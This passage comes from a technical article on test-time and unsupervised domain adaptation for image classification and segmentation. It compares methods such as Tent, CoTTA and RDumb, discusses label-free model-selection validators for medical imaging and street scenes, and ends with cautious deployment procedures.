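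This loss favours equally common classes, which is a poor assumption for street scenes. It can also cause confirmation bias. Liang and colleagues give the example of an image from class 2 with the probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, which training may push towards certainty about class 1. They therefore add pseudo-labels from a clustering step:

1. For each class, average the features of all target images, weighted by the probability that the model gives that class.
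2. Label each image with the class whose average is nearest, measured by cosine distance.
3. Recompute the averages from these labels and label the images again. One repetition is enough.

The image in the example gets the correct label if its features are closest to the average for class 2, even though the classifier gives class 1 a slightly higher score. But like ProDA's prototypes, these averages can reflect the model's mistakes.

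On Office-Home, a collection of pictures of everyday objects, SHOT reached 71.8% accuracy, compared with 67.6% for the best earlier method, which used the source images. Part of the lead may come from how Liang and colleagues trained the source model, since their softened labels and extra normalisation also improved it without adaptation. A hospital that receives a finished model can't make those training changes.

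Later methods mostly try to improve the pseudo-labels. In *Source-Free Domain Adaptation via Multi-view Contrastive Learning*, Farhadi, Mozayani and Zamanifar (2025) build the class averages from low-entropy images, compare several altered versions of each image and filter out doubtful labels. They report accuracy about 2% above the next best method on three benchmarks.

Both methods classify whole images. *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Fink and colleagues, 2022) tested CoTTA, which also works without source images, on segmentation. CoTTA raised a Cityscapes model's score on ACDC's bad-weather images from 56.7 to 58.6 mIoU. MIC, which keeps the Cityscapes images, reached 70.4 with the same backbone. The missing source data can't explain the whole difference, because MIC also trained on the target images many times and at a higher resolution, while CoTTA had to segment each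 image as it arrived.

### Recomputing the normalisation statistics

The simplest form of test-time adaptation changes no trained weights. Many convolutional networks contain *batch normalisation* layers, which rescale each feature g:

ĝ = γ · (g − μ) / σ + β

The model learns γ and β during training. The mean μ and standard deviation σ normally come from the source images, but the adaptation computes them from the current batch of target images.

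Suppose a feature has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 on clear images, and a road pixel has the value 12. The layer's output is +1 before γ and β are applied. In fog, the mean falls to 6, the standard deviation to 1 and the road pixel's value to 7. The output is then −1.5 with the clear-image statistics, but +1 again with the fog statistics. On distorted CIFAR-10 photographs, Wang and colleagues found that updating the statistics alone reduced the error rate from 43.5% to 20.4%.

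The new statistics also depend on which objects are in the batch. If a feature is 5 for cats and 1 for dogs, a balanced batch has a mean of 3, and subtracting the mean makes cats positive and dogs negative. In a batch of only cats, the mean is 5, so every cat becomes 0 and the feature no longer identifies it as a cat. Video often produces such batches because consecutive frames show the same objects.

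One remedy is to mix the source statistics with those of the new batch. The survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that gives the source statistics a weight of N₀ / (N₀ + n) for a batch of n images. With N₀ = 16 and a single image, the source statistics keep 94% of the weight. The team still has to choose N₀ without target labels.

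### Tent and CoTTA

Tent, a 2021 method, recomputes the statistics and also trains γ and β to lower the entropy of the model's predictions. γ and β make up less than 1% of a typical network's weights, so each update takes little computation. When Wang and colleagues reset Tent at the start of each new type of distortion, its error rate on CIFAR-10 was 18.6%. Without resets it was 20.7%, slightly worse than recomputing the statistics alone. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, Tent's error rate reached 90.4% by the fifteenth distortion.

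CoTTA updates all the weights and tries to limit the damage in three ways:

- An averaged teacher supplies the pseudo-labels.
- If the original model's confidence in an image is low, the teacher averages its predictions over several altered versions. For segmentation, these are mirrored and unmirrored copies at seven sizes.
- After every update, a random 1% or so of the student's weights return to their source values. At 1%, about half of the weights have gone back at least once after 69 updates.

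On CIFAR-10, the teacher reduced Tent's error rate from 20.7% to 18.3%, the altered versions reduced it to 17.4%, and restoring weights reduced it to 16.2%.

### Ten rounds of bad weather

In the standard segmentation test, a SegFormer trained on Cityscapes processes 400 ACDC images each of fog, night, rain and snow, in that order, for ten rounds. The table compares the mean mIoU reported in the 2026 survey with that in the original papers. The scores for each weather condition come from the original papers and show the change from the first round to the tenth. The last row comes from *Hybrid-TTA* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2024).

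| Method | Mean, survey | Mean, original | Fog | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 56.7 | 56.7 | 69.1 → 69.1 | 40.3 → 40.3 |
| New batch statistics | 55.3 | 52.0 | 62.3 → 62.3 | 38.0 → 38.0 |
| Tent | 54.2 | 52.3 | 69.0 → 61.8 | 40.2 → 29.8 |
| CoTTA | 59.3 | 58.6 | 70.9 → 70.8 | 41.2 → 41.0 |
| Hybrid-TTA | 62.2 | 62.2 | 70.3 → 69.9 | 44.5 → 49.5 |

The survey lists Hybrid-TTA at 74.2 in fog and 45.5 at night, which suggests gains of about 5 points in both. In the original results, the method gained almost nothing in fog and up to 9 points at night. The survey doesn't explain why its numbers differ, so the original ones are safer to use.

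In both versions, new batch statistics and Tent did worse than leaving the model alone. The round-by-round scores show that new batch statistics did harm from the start. SegFormer has only one batch normalisation layer, and with one image per batch, its new values depend heavily on that image's content. Tent did no harm in the first round, but its average over the four conditions then fell from about 57 to 48 by the tenth. A short trial would have missed this decline, and the model's confidence would probably not have revealed it either.

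Hybrid-TTA updates all the weights when the student and teacher disagree more than usual, which it treats as a sign of new conditions. Otherwise it updates only small added modules. It also hides parts of each image and trains the network to fill them in. In Park and colleagues' tests, updating all the weights every time scored 59.3. Adding the fill-in training raised the score to 61.9, and also switching between the two kinds of update raised it only slightly further, to 62.2.

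These gains may be smaller on a real drive. The ten rounds use the same images, so by the tenth round the model has trained nine times on each night scene it has to segment. A better starting model can also matter more than adaptation. Rein, which used a DINOv2 backbone and no bad-weather images, scored 77.6 on ACDC's test set. This is a rough comparison because the test images and resolution differ.

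Speed is another obstacle. On a workstation graphics card, Park and colleagues measured 8.0 images per second without adaptation, 3.6 with Tent, 2.0 with Hybrid-TTA and 0.1 with CoTTA. A car at 100 km/h covers about 280 metres in the ten seconds CoTTA takes to process one image. CoTTA ran more than five times as fast without the altered versions, but its score fell by 1.1 points.

### Collapse over long runs

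Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, say that a model has *collapsed* when its accuracy falls below that of the same model without adaptation. They built a test with 7.5 million images per run, in which one distortion gradually gives way to another while the difficulty stays constant. These are the average accuracies of a ResNet-50 at three levels of difficulty:

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
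|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| New batch statistics | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| ETA | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

ETA minimises entropy but skips images with uncertain predictions and images whose predictions resemble the running average. EATA adds a penalty for moving away from the original weights. RDumb is ETA, except that it returns the model to its original weights after every 1,000 updates. At medium difficulty, the resets raised accuracy from 1.1% to 38.9%.

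Recomputing the batch statistics didn't cause collapse, since each batch starts afresh and mistakes can't build up. Tent and CoTTA carry every update forward, so confirmation bias can keep growing. Entropy minimisation can also lead a model to put every image in the same class, and SHOT's loss is designed to prevent this.

Resetting the model loses little accuracy because the model adapts again quickly. ETA reached its best accuracy after about 200 updates with 64 images each. Press and colleagues tried several reset intervals on distortions they had set aside for this purpose. Accuracy was 42.1% with a reset every 125 updates and 46.7% with one every 1,000, and it stayed between 46.0% and 46.7% for intervals from 500 to 2,000. The interval therefore doesn't need precise tuning, at least for this kind of shift.

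RDumb's lead over EATA at the easy and hard levels was small compared with the variation between runs. Resets also don't always improve on the original model. With a Swin transformer at the hard level, RDumb scored 8.0%, while the unadapted model scored 9.3%.

### Freezing the teacher

Maharana and colleagues recommend averaged teachers as the default when there is enough memory, and describe CoTTA as stable over long runs. It was stable for ten rounds on ACDC, but those rounds total only 16,000 images. In *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026) argue that averaging only delays collapse, because the student's weights, including its mistakes, gradually replace the source weights in the teacher.

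To fix this, they keep the teacher at its source weights and use the student for predictions. The teacher still makes mistakes, but they don't get worse over time. The student can learn something new because it has to make consistent predictions for different versions of an image. Sójka and colleagues repeated the usual sequence of ImageNet distortions 20 times with four existing methods. Without adaptation, accuracy was 18.0%.

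| Method | Batches of 10, averaged teacher | Batches of 10, frozen teacher | Batches of 64, averaged teacher | Batches of 64, frozen teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaContrast | 2.3% | 39.5% | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| CoTTA | 3.8% | 27.6% | 52.8% | 35.4% |
| RoTTA | 24.4% | 33.6% | 13.2% | 32.9% |
| PETAL | 3.9% | 28.7% | 36.8% | 32.3% |

Small batches were especially risky with an averaged teacher. They give noisier statistics and lead to more model updates for the same number of images. Across five benchmarks and both batch sizes, the original methods scored at least one point below the unadapted model in 21 of 40 cases. With a frozen teacher, this happened in three cases, all with batches of 10.

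Freezing the teacher also limits how much the model can learn. With the larger batches, it reduced CoTTA's accuracy from 52.8% to 35.4%. But the averaged teacher's higher score depended on a suitable learning rate. When the rate was ten times as high, accuracy fell to 4.1% with the averaged teacher and 25.7% with the frozen one. A team without target labels can't easily tell whether its learning rate is suitable.

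Resets remain competitive with this newer method. With batches of 64, RDumb averaged 53.3% over the five benchmarks, compared with 50.4% for the best method with a frozen teacher. With batches of 10, RDumb averaged 46.2% and the best frozen-teacher method averaged 48.8%.

Other researchers have also looked for a reference that can't drift with the model. Maharana and colleagues describe a 2026 method that uses a frozen CLIP model as an outside teacher. They also describe a 2025 proposal to update the model only after detecting a significant shift, though a shift test can't show whether the update it triggers helps.

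Detecting a collapse early is harder. Press and colleagues found that the network's weights grow during entropy minimisation, but the sharp growth came only after accuracy had collapsed. The difference between student and teacher, which Hybrid-TTA uses to detect new conditions, is also a poor warning sign, because an averaged teacher stays close to the student as both get worse. The variety of the model's features is a more promising signal. Sójka and colleagues found that it fell severely when models collapsed, and it can be measured without labels.

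### Operating rules

A team that uses test-time adaptation should keep the original model running beside the adapted one, at least on a sample of images. If the two disagree on 3% of images, their accuracies can differ by at most 3 percentage points, whatever the correct labels are. For segmentation, the same limit applies to pixel accuracy but not to mIoU, so tracking disagreement for each class is also useful.

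Labels are needed to tell which model is better, since high disagreement alone doesn't show this. The images to label are those on which the models disagree, because images on which they agree can't affect the difference in accuracy. If a person labels 100 random disagreements and finds that the original model is right in 55 and the adapted one in 30, the team should go back to the original.

The log should also contain the share of predictions in each class, how much the features vary, the number of updates since the last reset, and regular copies of the weights. If almost all predictions fall into one class, the model may have collapsed, although an empty motorway can produce a similar pattern.

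Resets should follow a fixed schedule, because no alarm is reliable enough to replace one. RDumb's results suggest an interval several times as long as the model needs to adapt. Its interval of 1,000 updates would last about eight minutes for a model that updates on single images twice a second. That interval comes from image classification with batches of 64, so a team working on segmentation should first test several intervals on a long labelled recording. An extra reset makes sense when conditions clearly change, for example at the end of a tunnel, or when disagreement with the original model rises sharply.

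In some situations the model shouldn't update at all. A dirty lens or broken sensor produces images with little to learn from. Long stretches with the same few classes distort the statistics, and objects from unknown classes get the wrong pseudo-labels. Maharana and colleagues also warn that an attacker could design images that corrupt the model for all later users.

Freezing the model's weights is also the better default when a wrong prediction could injure someone, because a safety test covers only the weights it was run on. For example, a hospital scanner's images often change mainly when someone services or replaces the machine. The hospital can then adapt the model offline, test it on labelled scans and keep it fixed until the next change.

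## Selecting the adapted model to deploy

Adapting a model offline produces far more models than a team can use. A hospital that tries nine methods at three strengths each, and saves the network 50 times during every training run, ends up with 1,350 *checkpoints* (saved versions) and can deploy only one. It has no target labels to show which checkpoint is most accurate, so it needs a *validator*, a score computed from only source labels and unlabelled target images that should rank the checkpoints roughly as their target accuracy would.

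### Target labels in published results

Researchers have mostly avoided this problem by using target labels to choose models. In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2021) checked 49 papers from leading conferences, 35 of which had official code. The code for 30 papers selected models using all the target labels, and the code for three more used some of the labels or combined them with another score. Six papers described one of three established label-free validators, but the code for five of them used target labels instead.

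*Better Practices for Domain Adaptation* (2023) argues that this *oracle selection* has made the field's progress look greater than it is. Weak baselines had a similar effect. Musgrave and colleagues reimplemented algorithms from 20 papers and searched for good settings for each, still using oracle selection. Papers from 2021 had reported beating DANN by up to 20.3 points on Office-Home, the collection of everyday objects. In the new comparison, the largest lead was 7.9 points.

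### The main validators and how they fail

The simplest validator is accuracy on held-out source images. It can be completely wrong, as in the earlier shifted-intervals example, where a model with no source error misclassifies every target input. It can still help rule out poor models. Musgrave and colleagues found that models with low source accuracy also did badly on the target, although high source accuracy didn't guarantee good target performance.

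*Importance-weighted validation* corrects the source error for the shift. Each held-out source image counts in proportion to how much more common such images are in the target:

R̂ₜ = (1/n) Σᵢ w(xᵢ) ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), with w(x) = Pₜ(x) / Pₛ(x)

The earlier classifier misclassifies every snowy image and 1% of the others. If 1% of source images and half of target images show snow, each snowy source image has a weight of 50 and every other source image has a weight of about 0.505. The weighted error is 0.01 × 50 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.505 × 0.01, or 50.5%, which is the true target error.

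*Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes two weaknesses of this estimate. First, its variance has no upper limit. A sample of 1,000 source images contains about ten with snow, but the estimate is 35.5% if the sample contains seven and 65.5% if it contains 13. Second, the source must contain every kind of image that occurs in the target. If it has no snow, the other images get a weight of 0.5 and the estimate is 0.5%, while the true error is 50.5%.

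Their own method, *Deep Embedded Validation* (DEV), computes the weights from the network's features, because adaptation usually brings the two domains closer together there. A domain classifier supplies the probabilities:

w(x) = (nₛ / nₜ) · P(target | features) / P(source | features)

With equal numbers of source and target images, a source image that looks 80% likely to come from the target gets a weight of 4. DEV also reduces the variance. The weights should average 1, so a sample with an average of 1.2 contains too many target-like images, and DEV corrects the estimate for this:

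R̂_DEV = mean(wℓ) + η · (mean(w) − 1), with η = −Cov(wℓ, w) / Var(w)

DEV divides by the variance of the weights, which Musgrave and colleagues warn can produce enormous or undefined scores when the weights are nearly equal. A more basic problem is that the weights are right only if images with the same features have the same label in both domains, and adaptation can break this condition. After the shifted intervals are aligned, no domain classifier can tell source from target, so every weight is 1 and DEV estimates an error of 0 for a model that gets every target label wrong.

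Other validators use only the target images. *Entropy* selects the most confident model, even if it puts every image in the same class. *Information maximisation* is SHOT's loss with the sign reversed, so a model also scores higher for using all the classes. As with SHOT, however, the best score requires predicting every class equally often. In AIBL, an Australian collection of brain scans, 14% of the people have Alzheimer's disease. A model that diagnoses everyone correctly with full confidence scores 0.59 bits. An equally confident model that diagnoses half the people with Alzheimer's scores 1 bit, the maximum, although at least 36% of its diagnoses are wrong.

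*Soft neighbourhood density* (SND) measures how tightly the target images cluster. It compares the features of all pairs of images, turns each image's similarities into probabilities and averages their entropy. A higher average counts as better. If 100 images form two tight clusters of 50, each image has 49 equally close neighbours, and the entropy is log₂ 49, or 5.6 bits. If the network gives all 100 images the same features, the entropy rises to log₂ 99, or 6.6 bits, so a network that cannot tell the images apart gets the better score.

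In *circular validation*, the team adapts from source to target, labels the target images with the new model, adapts back from those labels to the source, and compares the result with the true source labels. This doubles the training time, and errors in the two adaptations can cancel out. With the shifted intervals, the first adaptation mislabels every target input, but the second labels every source input correctly.

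### What label-free selection costs

Musgrave and colleagues compared three validators with oracle selection on 11 image classification tasks, choosing among all algorithms and settings at once. They first discarded models whose source accuracy was below 98% of the source-only model's. The best remaining models averaged about 82% accuracy on the target. Choosing by information maximisation gave 68.7%, and choosing by DEV gave 67.5%. Choosing by SND gave a model at chance level on every task, as did choosing by DEV without the source-accuracy filter. On most tasks, these drops in accuracy were much larger than the differences between good and mediocre algorithms.

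Fixing the algorithm in advance can help. When DEV was used to select only among versions of a single algorithm, it lost an average of 3.3 points with MCC and 16.0 with GVB.

In *SKADA-Bench*, Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues (2024) mainly tested 20 shallow methods, which adapt precomputed features instead of training a deep network. Their 51 pairs of domains included images, text, tables and brain signals. They set some target data aside for the final test, split the rest again to choose settings without labels, and repeated this with different splits. The correlation between a model's validation score and its target accuracy was 0.71 for circular validation, 0.56 for importance weighting, and at most 0.06 for DEV, entropy and SND. Even with the two best validators, a model with a score close to 1 could have an accuracy anywhere between 50% and 100%.

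Some methods lost up to 10% of accuracy compared with oracle selection. Average losses also hide occasional severe failures, and *Towards Reliable Model Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) emphasises that a selection method should above all avoid the worst candidates.

### Eighty thousand medical models

The most relevant evidence for hospitals comes from *How Far from Clinical Deployment?* (August 2026), in which Xiong, Gallée and colleagues trained over 80,000 checkpoints with ten adaptation algorithms and compared 13 validators. Their eleven scenarios cover Alzheimer's disease on brain MRI, pneumonia on chest X-rays and glaucoma on two types of retinal image. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for people with and without the disease.

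In one scenario, the labelled scans came from ADNI-1, an early phase of a large Alzheimer's study, and the target scans came from a later phase, ADNI-2. Each row of the table shows results for one selection rule, used for both the source-only and the adapted checkpoints. DEV-N is a variant of DEV with normalised weights.

| Selected by | Source-only | All algorithms | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
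| Target labels (oracle) | 88.2% | 93.2% | +5.0 |
| DEV-N | 80.9% | 85.7% | +4.8 |
| Source error | 81.2% | 84.4% | +3.2 |
| DEV | 78.0% | 84.4% | +6.4 |
| Information maximisation | 84.2% | 83.2% | −1.0 |
| SND | 73.9% | 80.7% | +6.8 |
| Entropy | 60.9% | 50.0% | −10.9 |

Of the 13 validators, DEV-N selected the best adapted model, which scored 85.7%, 7.5 points below the best one available. When DEV-N also selected the source-only model, adaptation added 4.8 points, almost as much as under oracle selection, which uses target labels. The 88.2% source-only score is not a fair baseline for DEV-N's 85.7% because it also depends on those labels.

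However, that result depends on the validator. With eight of the 13 validators, choosing across all algorithms gave a less accurate model than choosing among the source-only checkpoints. The best source-only checkpoint that any validator chose reached 85.2%, so most of the benefit of adaptation disappears if a team happens to use that validator to choose its baseline.

Over all eleven scenarios, the best available models averaged 84.5%, and the models selected with each scenario's best validator averaged 6.4 points lower. The loss in practice would probably be larger, because Xiong and colleagues used the target labels to identify the best validator for each scenario. DEV-N was the best validator for ADNI-2, but on one pair of X-ray collections the model selected with it reached 54.7%. The best available model for that pair reached 82.9%, and the source-only model selected with DEV-N reached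 68.6%.

In another respect, the 6.4 points may be too high. The oracle picks the model that scores highest on the same images used to report its accuracy, so luck inflates the result. With only about 80 people in each ADNI-2 test fold, the measured accuracy of a model that is right 90% of the time has a standard error of more than three points. But the largest gap, 10.6 points, occurred between two much larger X-ray collections, so luck can't be the whole explanation.

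Xiong and colleagues repeated that X-ray scenario with other backbones. The gap was 10.6 points with ResNet-50, 8.3 with ResMLP, 7.6 with ConvNeXt and 6.1 with DeiT, a vision transformer. A better backbone may therefore narrow the gap, but this is only one scenario.

The validators ranked checkpoints inconsistently. For one retinal scenario, the validator BNM had a rank correlation with accuracy of 0.88 among one algorithm's checkpoints and −0.42 among another's. Ranking checkpoints from different algorithms was harder still. On ADNI-2, source error had a correlation of 0.57 within one algorithm but −0.04 across all algorithms. The −0.04 figure covers only each algorithm's ten highest-scoring checkpoints, and restricting the range this way tends to lower a correlation, so the true contrast may be smaller.

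One cause is probably that several validators measure what an algorithm was trained to optimise. MCC, for example, is both a training loss and a validator. Xiong and colleagues adapted models from ADNI-2 to ADNI-1 and used the MCC validator to choose one from across all algorithms. Its accuracy was 73.6%, the same as when they chose only among models trained with the MCC loss. When they used the validator to choose among models trained with any one of the other algorithms, the chosen model was more accurate.

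### Combining many validators

If no single validator is reliable, a team can combine several. In the August study, Xiong and colleagues used every validator to select one checkpoint from each algorithm, then averaged the predictions of all the selected models. This ensemble scored 78.0% on average, about the same as the 78.2% from the best validator in each scenario, and it didn't need target labels to identify that validator.

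Much of the ensemble's remaining gap to the oracle's 84.5% comes from the X-ray pair where DEV-N did badly. The ensemble reached only 55.1% on that pair because it included too many poor models. Without that pair, it would have averaged 80.3%, against 78.5% for the best validators.

An ensemble can contain more than a hundred networks, which is expensive to run. In a July 2026 paper from the same group, Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging*, use it only as a reference for choosing one model:

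1. Within each algorithm, each validator nominates its highest-scoring checkpoint.
2. For each target image, average the class probabilities of all nominated checkpoints, and take the most probable class as the reference label.
3. For each candidate and each class, compute the share of images with that reference label to which the candidate gives the same label. Average these shares over the classes.
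4. Deploy the candidate with the highest average.

On seven brain and chest scenarios, this raised average accuracy to 84.5%, from 81.5% with DEV-N, the best single validator. The gap to the oracle fell from 9.3 to 6.4 points. The August figure is also 6.4, but only by coincidence, since it covers eleven scenarios with a different validator in each.

A simpler baseline, averaging all checkpoints without validators, already reduced the gap to 7.8 points. Letting each validator nominate checkpoints from the whole pool, regardless of algorithm, reduced it only to 9.1 points. Both the two-level design and plain averaging therefore help.

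The seven scenarios don't include the X-ray pair on which the August ensemble failed. The reference labels come from the same kind of ensemble, so this method would probably fail on that pair too. The method also needs many models. On brain scans, each training run took 6 to 15 hours, so training nine algorithms at three strengths each would take about 160 to 400 hours on one graphics card.

### What target labels buy

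Xiong and colleagues also tried choosing the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on a few labelled target images. They used 5 to 25 scans for brain MRI and 1% to 5% of the images elsewhere. Average accuracy rose from 74.8% with the smallest labelled sets to 79.5% with the largest. Even the largest sets closed only about a fifth of the gap between the best validators and the oracle.

A few labels aren't enough to distinguish among a thousand candidate models. A model with a true accuracy of 80% has a 0.4% chance of classifying all 25 scans in a random sample correctly. Among 1,350 such models with independent errors, about five would get a perfect score by luck. Among ten, a perfect score would be rare, so a small set of labels is more useful for choosing from a shortlist.

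Measuring the accuracy of the chosen model takes more labels. For a model with 85% accuracy, the 95% interval is roughly

±1.96 · √(0.85 × 0.15 / n)

which is ±7 points for 100 random images and ±3.5 for 400. Halving the interval always takes four times as many labels.

Images used to choose a model shouldn't also be used to calculate its final score. If ten models all have a true accuracy of 85% and make independent errors, the best of them will score about 90% on a set of 100 images.

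You et al. and Musgrave et al. object that a team with any target labels should train on them. Training on a small share of the labels can bring a model close to full supervision, as the earlier Cityscapes results showed. But a team can't tell whether the finished model works by testing it on labels used for training. When choosing the wrong model can lower the score by 28 points, as happened with DEV-N on one pair of X-ray collections, keeping some labels for testing seems well worth a slightly smaller training set.

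### Choosing which street scenes to label

For segmentation, each label costs so much that the choice of images could matter. Yan, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *TC-ADA*, a September 2026 paper, choose all the images for labelling in one round:

1. Compute DINOv3 features for each whole target image and for the eight cells of a 2 × 4 grid, so that small objects don't disappear in the average.
2. Score each image by multiplying its distance from the images already chosen, a weight for how many similar images exist, and a weight for rare classes that an adapted model predicts confidently.
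3. Add the image with the highest score, update the distances and repeat until the labelling budget is used up.
4. Label these images completely, and train on them together with the source data and the remaining unlabelled images.

The table compares the resulting mIoU with that of the same network trained on all the target labels.

| Source → target | Images labelled | TC-ADA | All target labels |
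|---|---|---|---|
| GTA5 → Cityscapes | 46 of 2,975 | 80.6 | 82.5 |
| SYNTHIA → Cityscapes, 16 classes | 46 of 2,975 | 81.3 | 82.8 |
| Cityscapes → ACDC | 25 of 1,600 | 77.7 | 77.7 |
| Cityscapes → MUSES (bad weather) | 23 of 1,500 | 78.2 | 79.3 |
| Cityscapes → Mapillary Vistas | 140 of 18,000 | 79.2 | 80.0 |

At ACDC's labelling rate, 25 images take about 83 hours, compared with about 5,300 for all 1,600.

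Having some labelled target images mattered much more than which images were labelled. With the same training procedure but randomly chosen images, scores averaged 76.9 on ACDC and 80.1 on Cityscapes over three samples, only 0.8 and 0.5 points below TC-ADA. DACS, which uses no target labels, scored 72.9 and 77.1 on the same network. Yan and colleagues also chose parts of TC-ADA's selection rule by comparing mIoU on labelled target images, which may explain some of TC-ADA's small lead.

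Choosing the images the model is least certain about, a common approach, didn't reliably help. On ACDC, choosing the images with the highest entropy scored 76.7, against 76.6 for one random selection. Adding uncertainty to a rule based on distance and density lowered the average over four targets by 0.1 points, while adding rare classes raised it by 0.5.

Images chosen in this way overrepresent rare classes, so estimating accuracy on ordinary streets still takes a separate random sample.

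### From classification to segmentation

The validator comparisons by Musgrave, Lalou, Xiong and their colleagues cover only classification. Xiong and colleagues suspect that the selection gap could be wider in segmentation, and there are good reasons to expect some validators to do worse there. Information maximisation favours equal class areas, so it would reward a model for labelling far too many pixels as riders. Average entropy mostly reflects roads, buildings and sky. SND would have to compare about 137 billion pairs of pixels for a single 1024 × 512 image, so a team could apply it only to a sample of the pixels.

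However, a project that follows one established training procedure has fewer models to choose from. With fixed settings and labelled images, TC-ADA's scores had a standard deviation of only about 0.1 points across training runs. Methods also differ in how much a wrong setting hurts performance, as the earlier comparison of FDA with feature alignment showed. A team without target labels should probably prefer a method that tolerates poor settings, even if its best published score is slightly lower.

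### A release procedure

A cautious team could proceed as follows:

1. Train a source-only baseline with the same backbone, image resolution and schedule as the adapted models. Choose its checkpoint by the same rule as theirs.
2. Train a few candidates with methods that have worked on a similar shift, and keep the baseline among them. Discard any candidate whose source accuracy is below about 98% of the baseline's, or whose predictions on the target nearly all fall into one class.
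3. Write down the selection rule before looking at any target labels. With several algorithms, agreement with a combined reference is a reasonable rule for drawing up a shortlist of perhaps five models. With one algorithm, a fixed published schedule may be enough. If some labels are available for selection, use them on the shortlist.
4. Compare the chosen model with the baseline on a new random sample of target images. Suppose the two disagree on 40 of 400 scans in a yes-or-no diagnosis, and the adapted model is right on 28 of these. It leads by 16 scans, or 4 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 1 to 7 points. This comparison needs labels only for the 40 disagreements, but measuring either model's accuracy needs labels for all 400.
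5. Review each class separately. For a diagnosis, this means the share of sick people the model detects and the share of healthy people it clears. For street scenes, it means the IoU of each class and a look at the confusions between them, since a higher mean can hide a loss on traffic lights. Rare classes need extra examples. Even if a model finds all of 30 randomly chosen riders, it could still miss up to about 10% of riders in general.
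6. Deploy the baseline if the adapted model has no clear lead or does worse on a class that matters for safety. If the baseline isn't good enough either, leave the decisions to people and collect more labels. After releasing an adapted model, keep the baseline ready to replace it, and repeat the labelled check when the scanner, camera or population changes.
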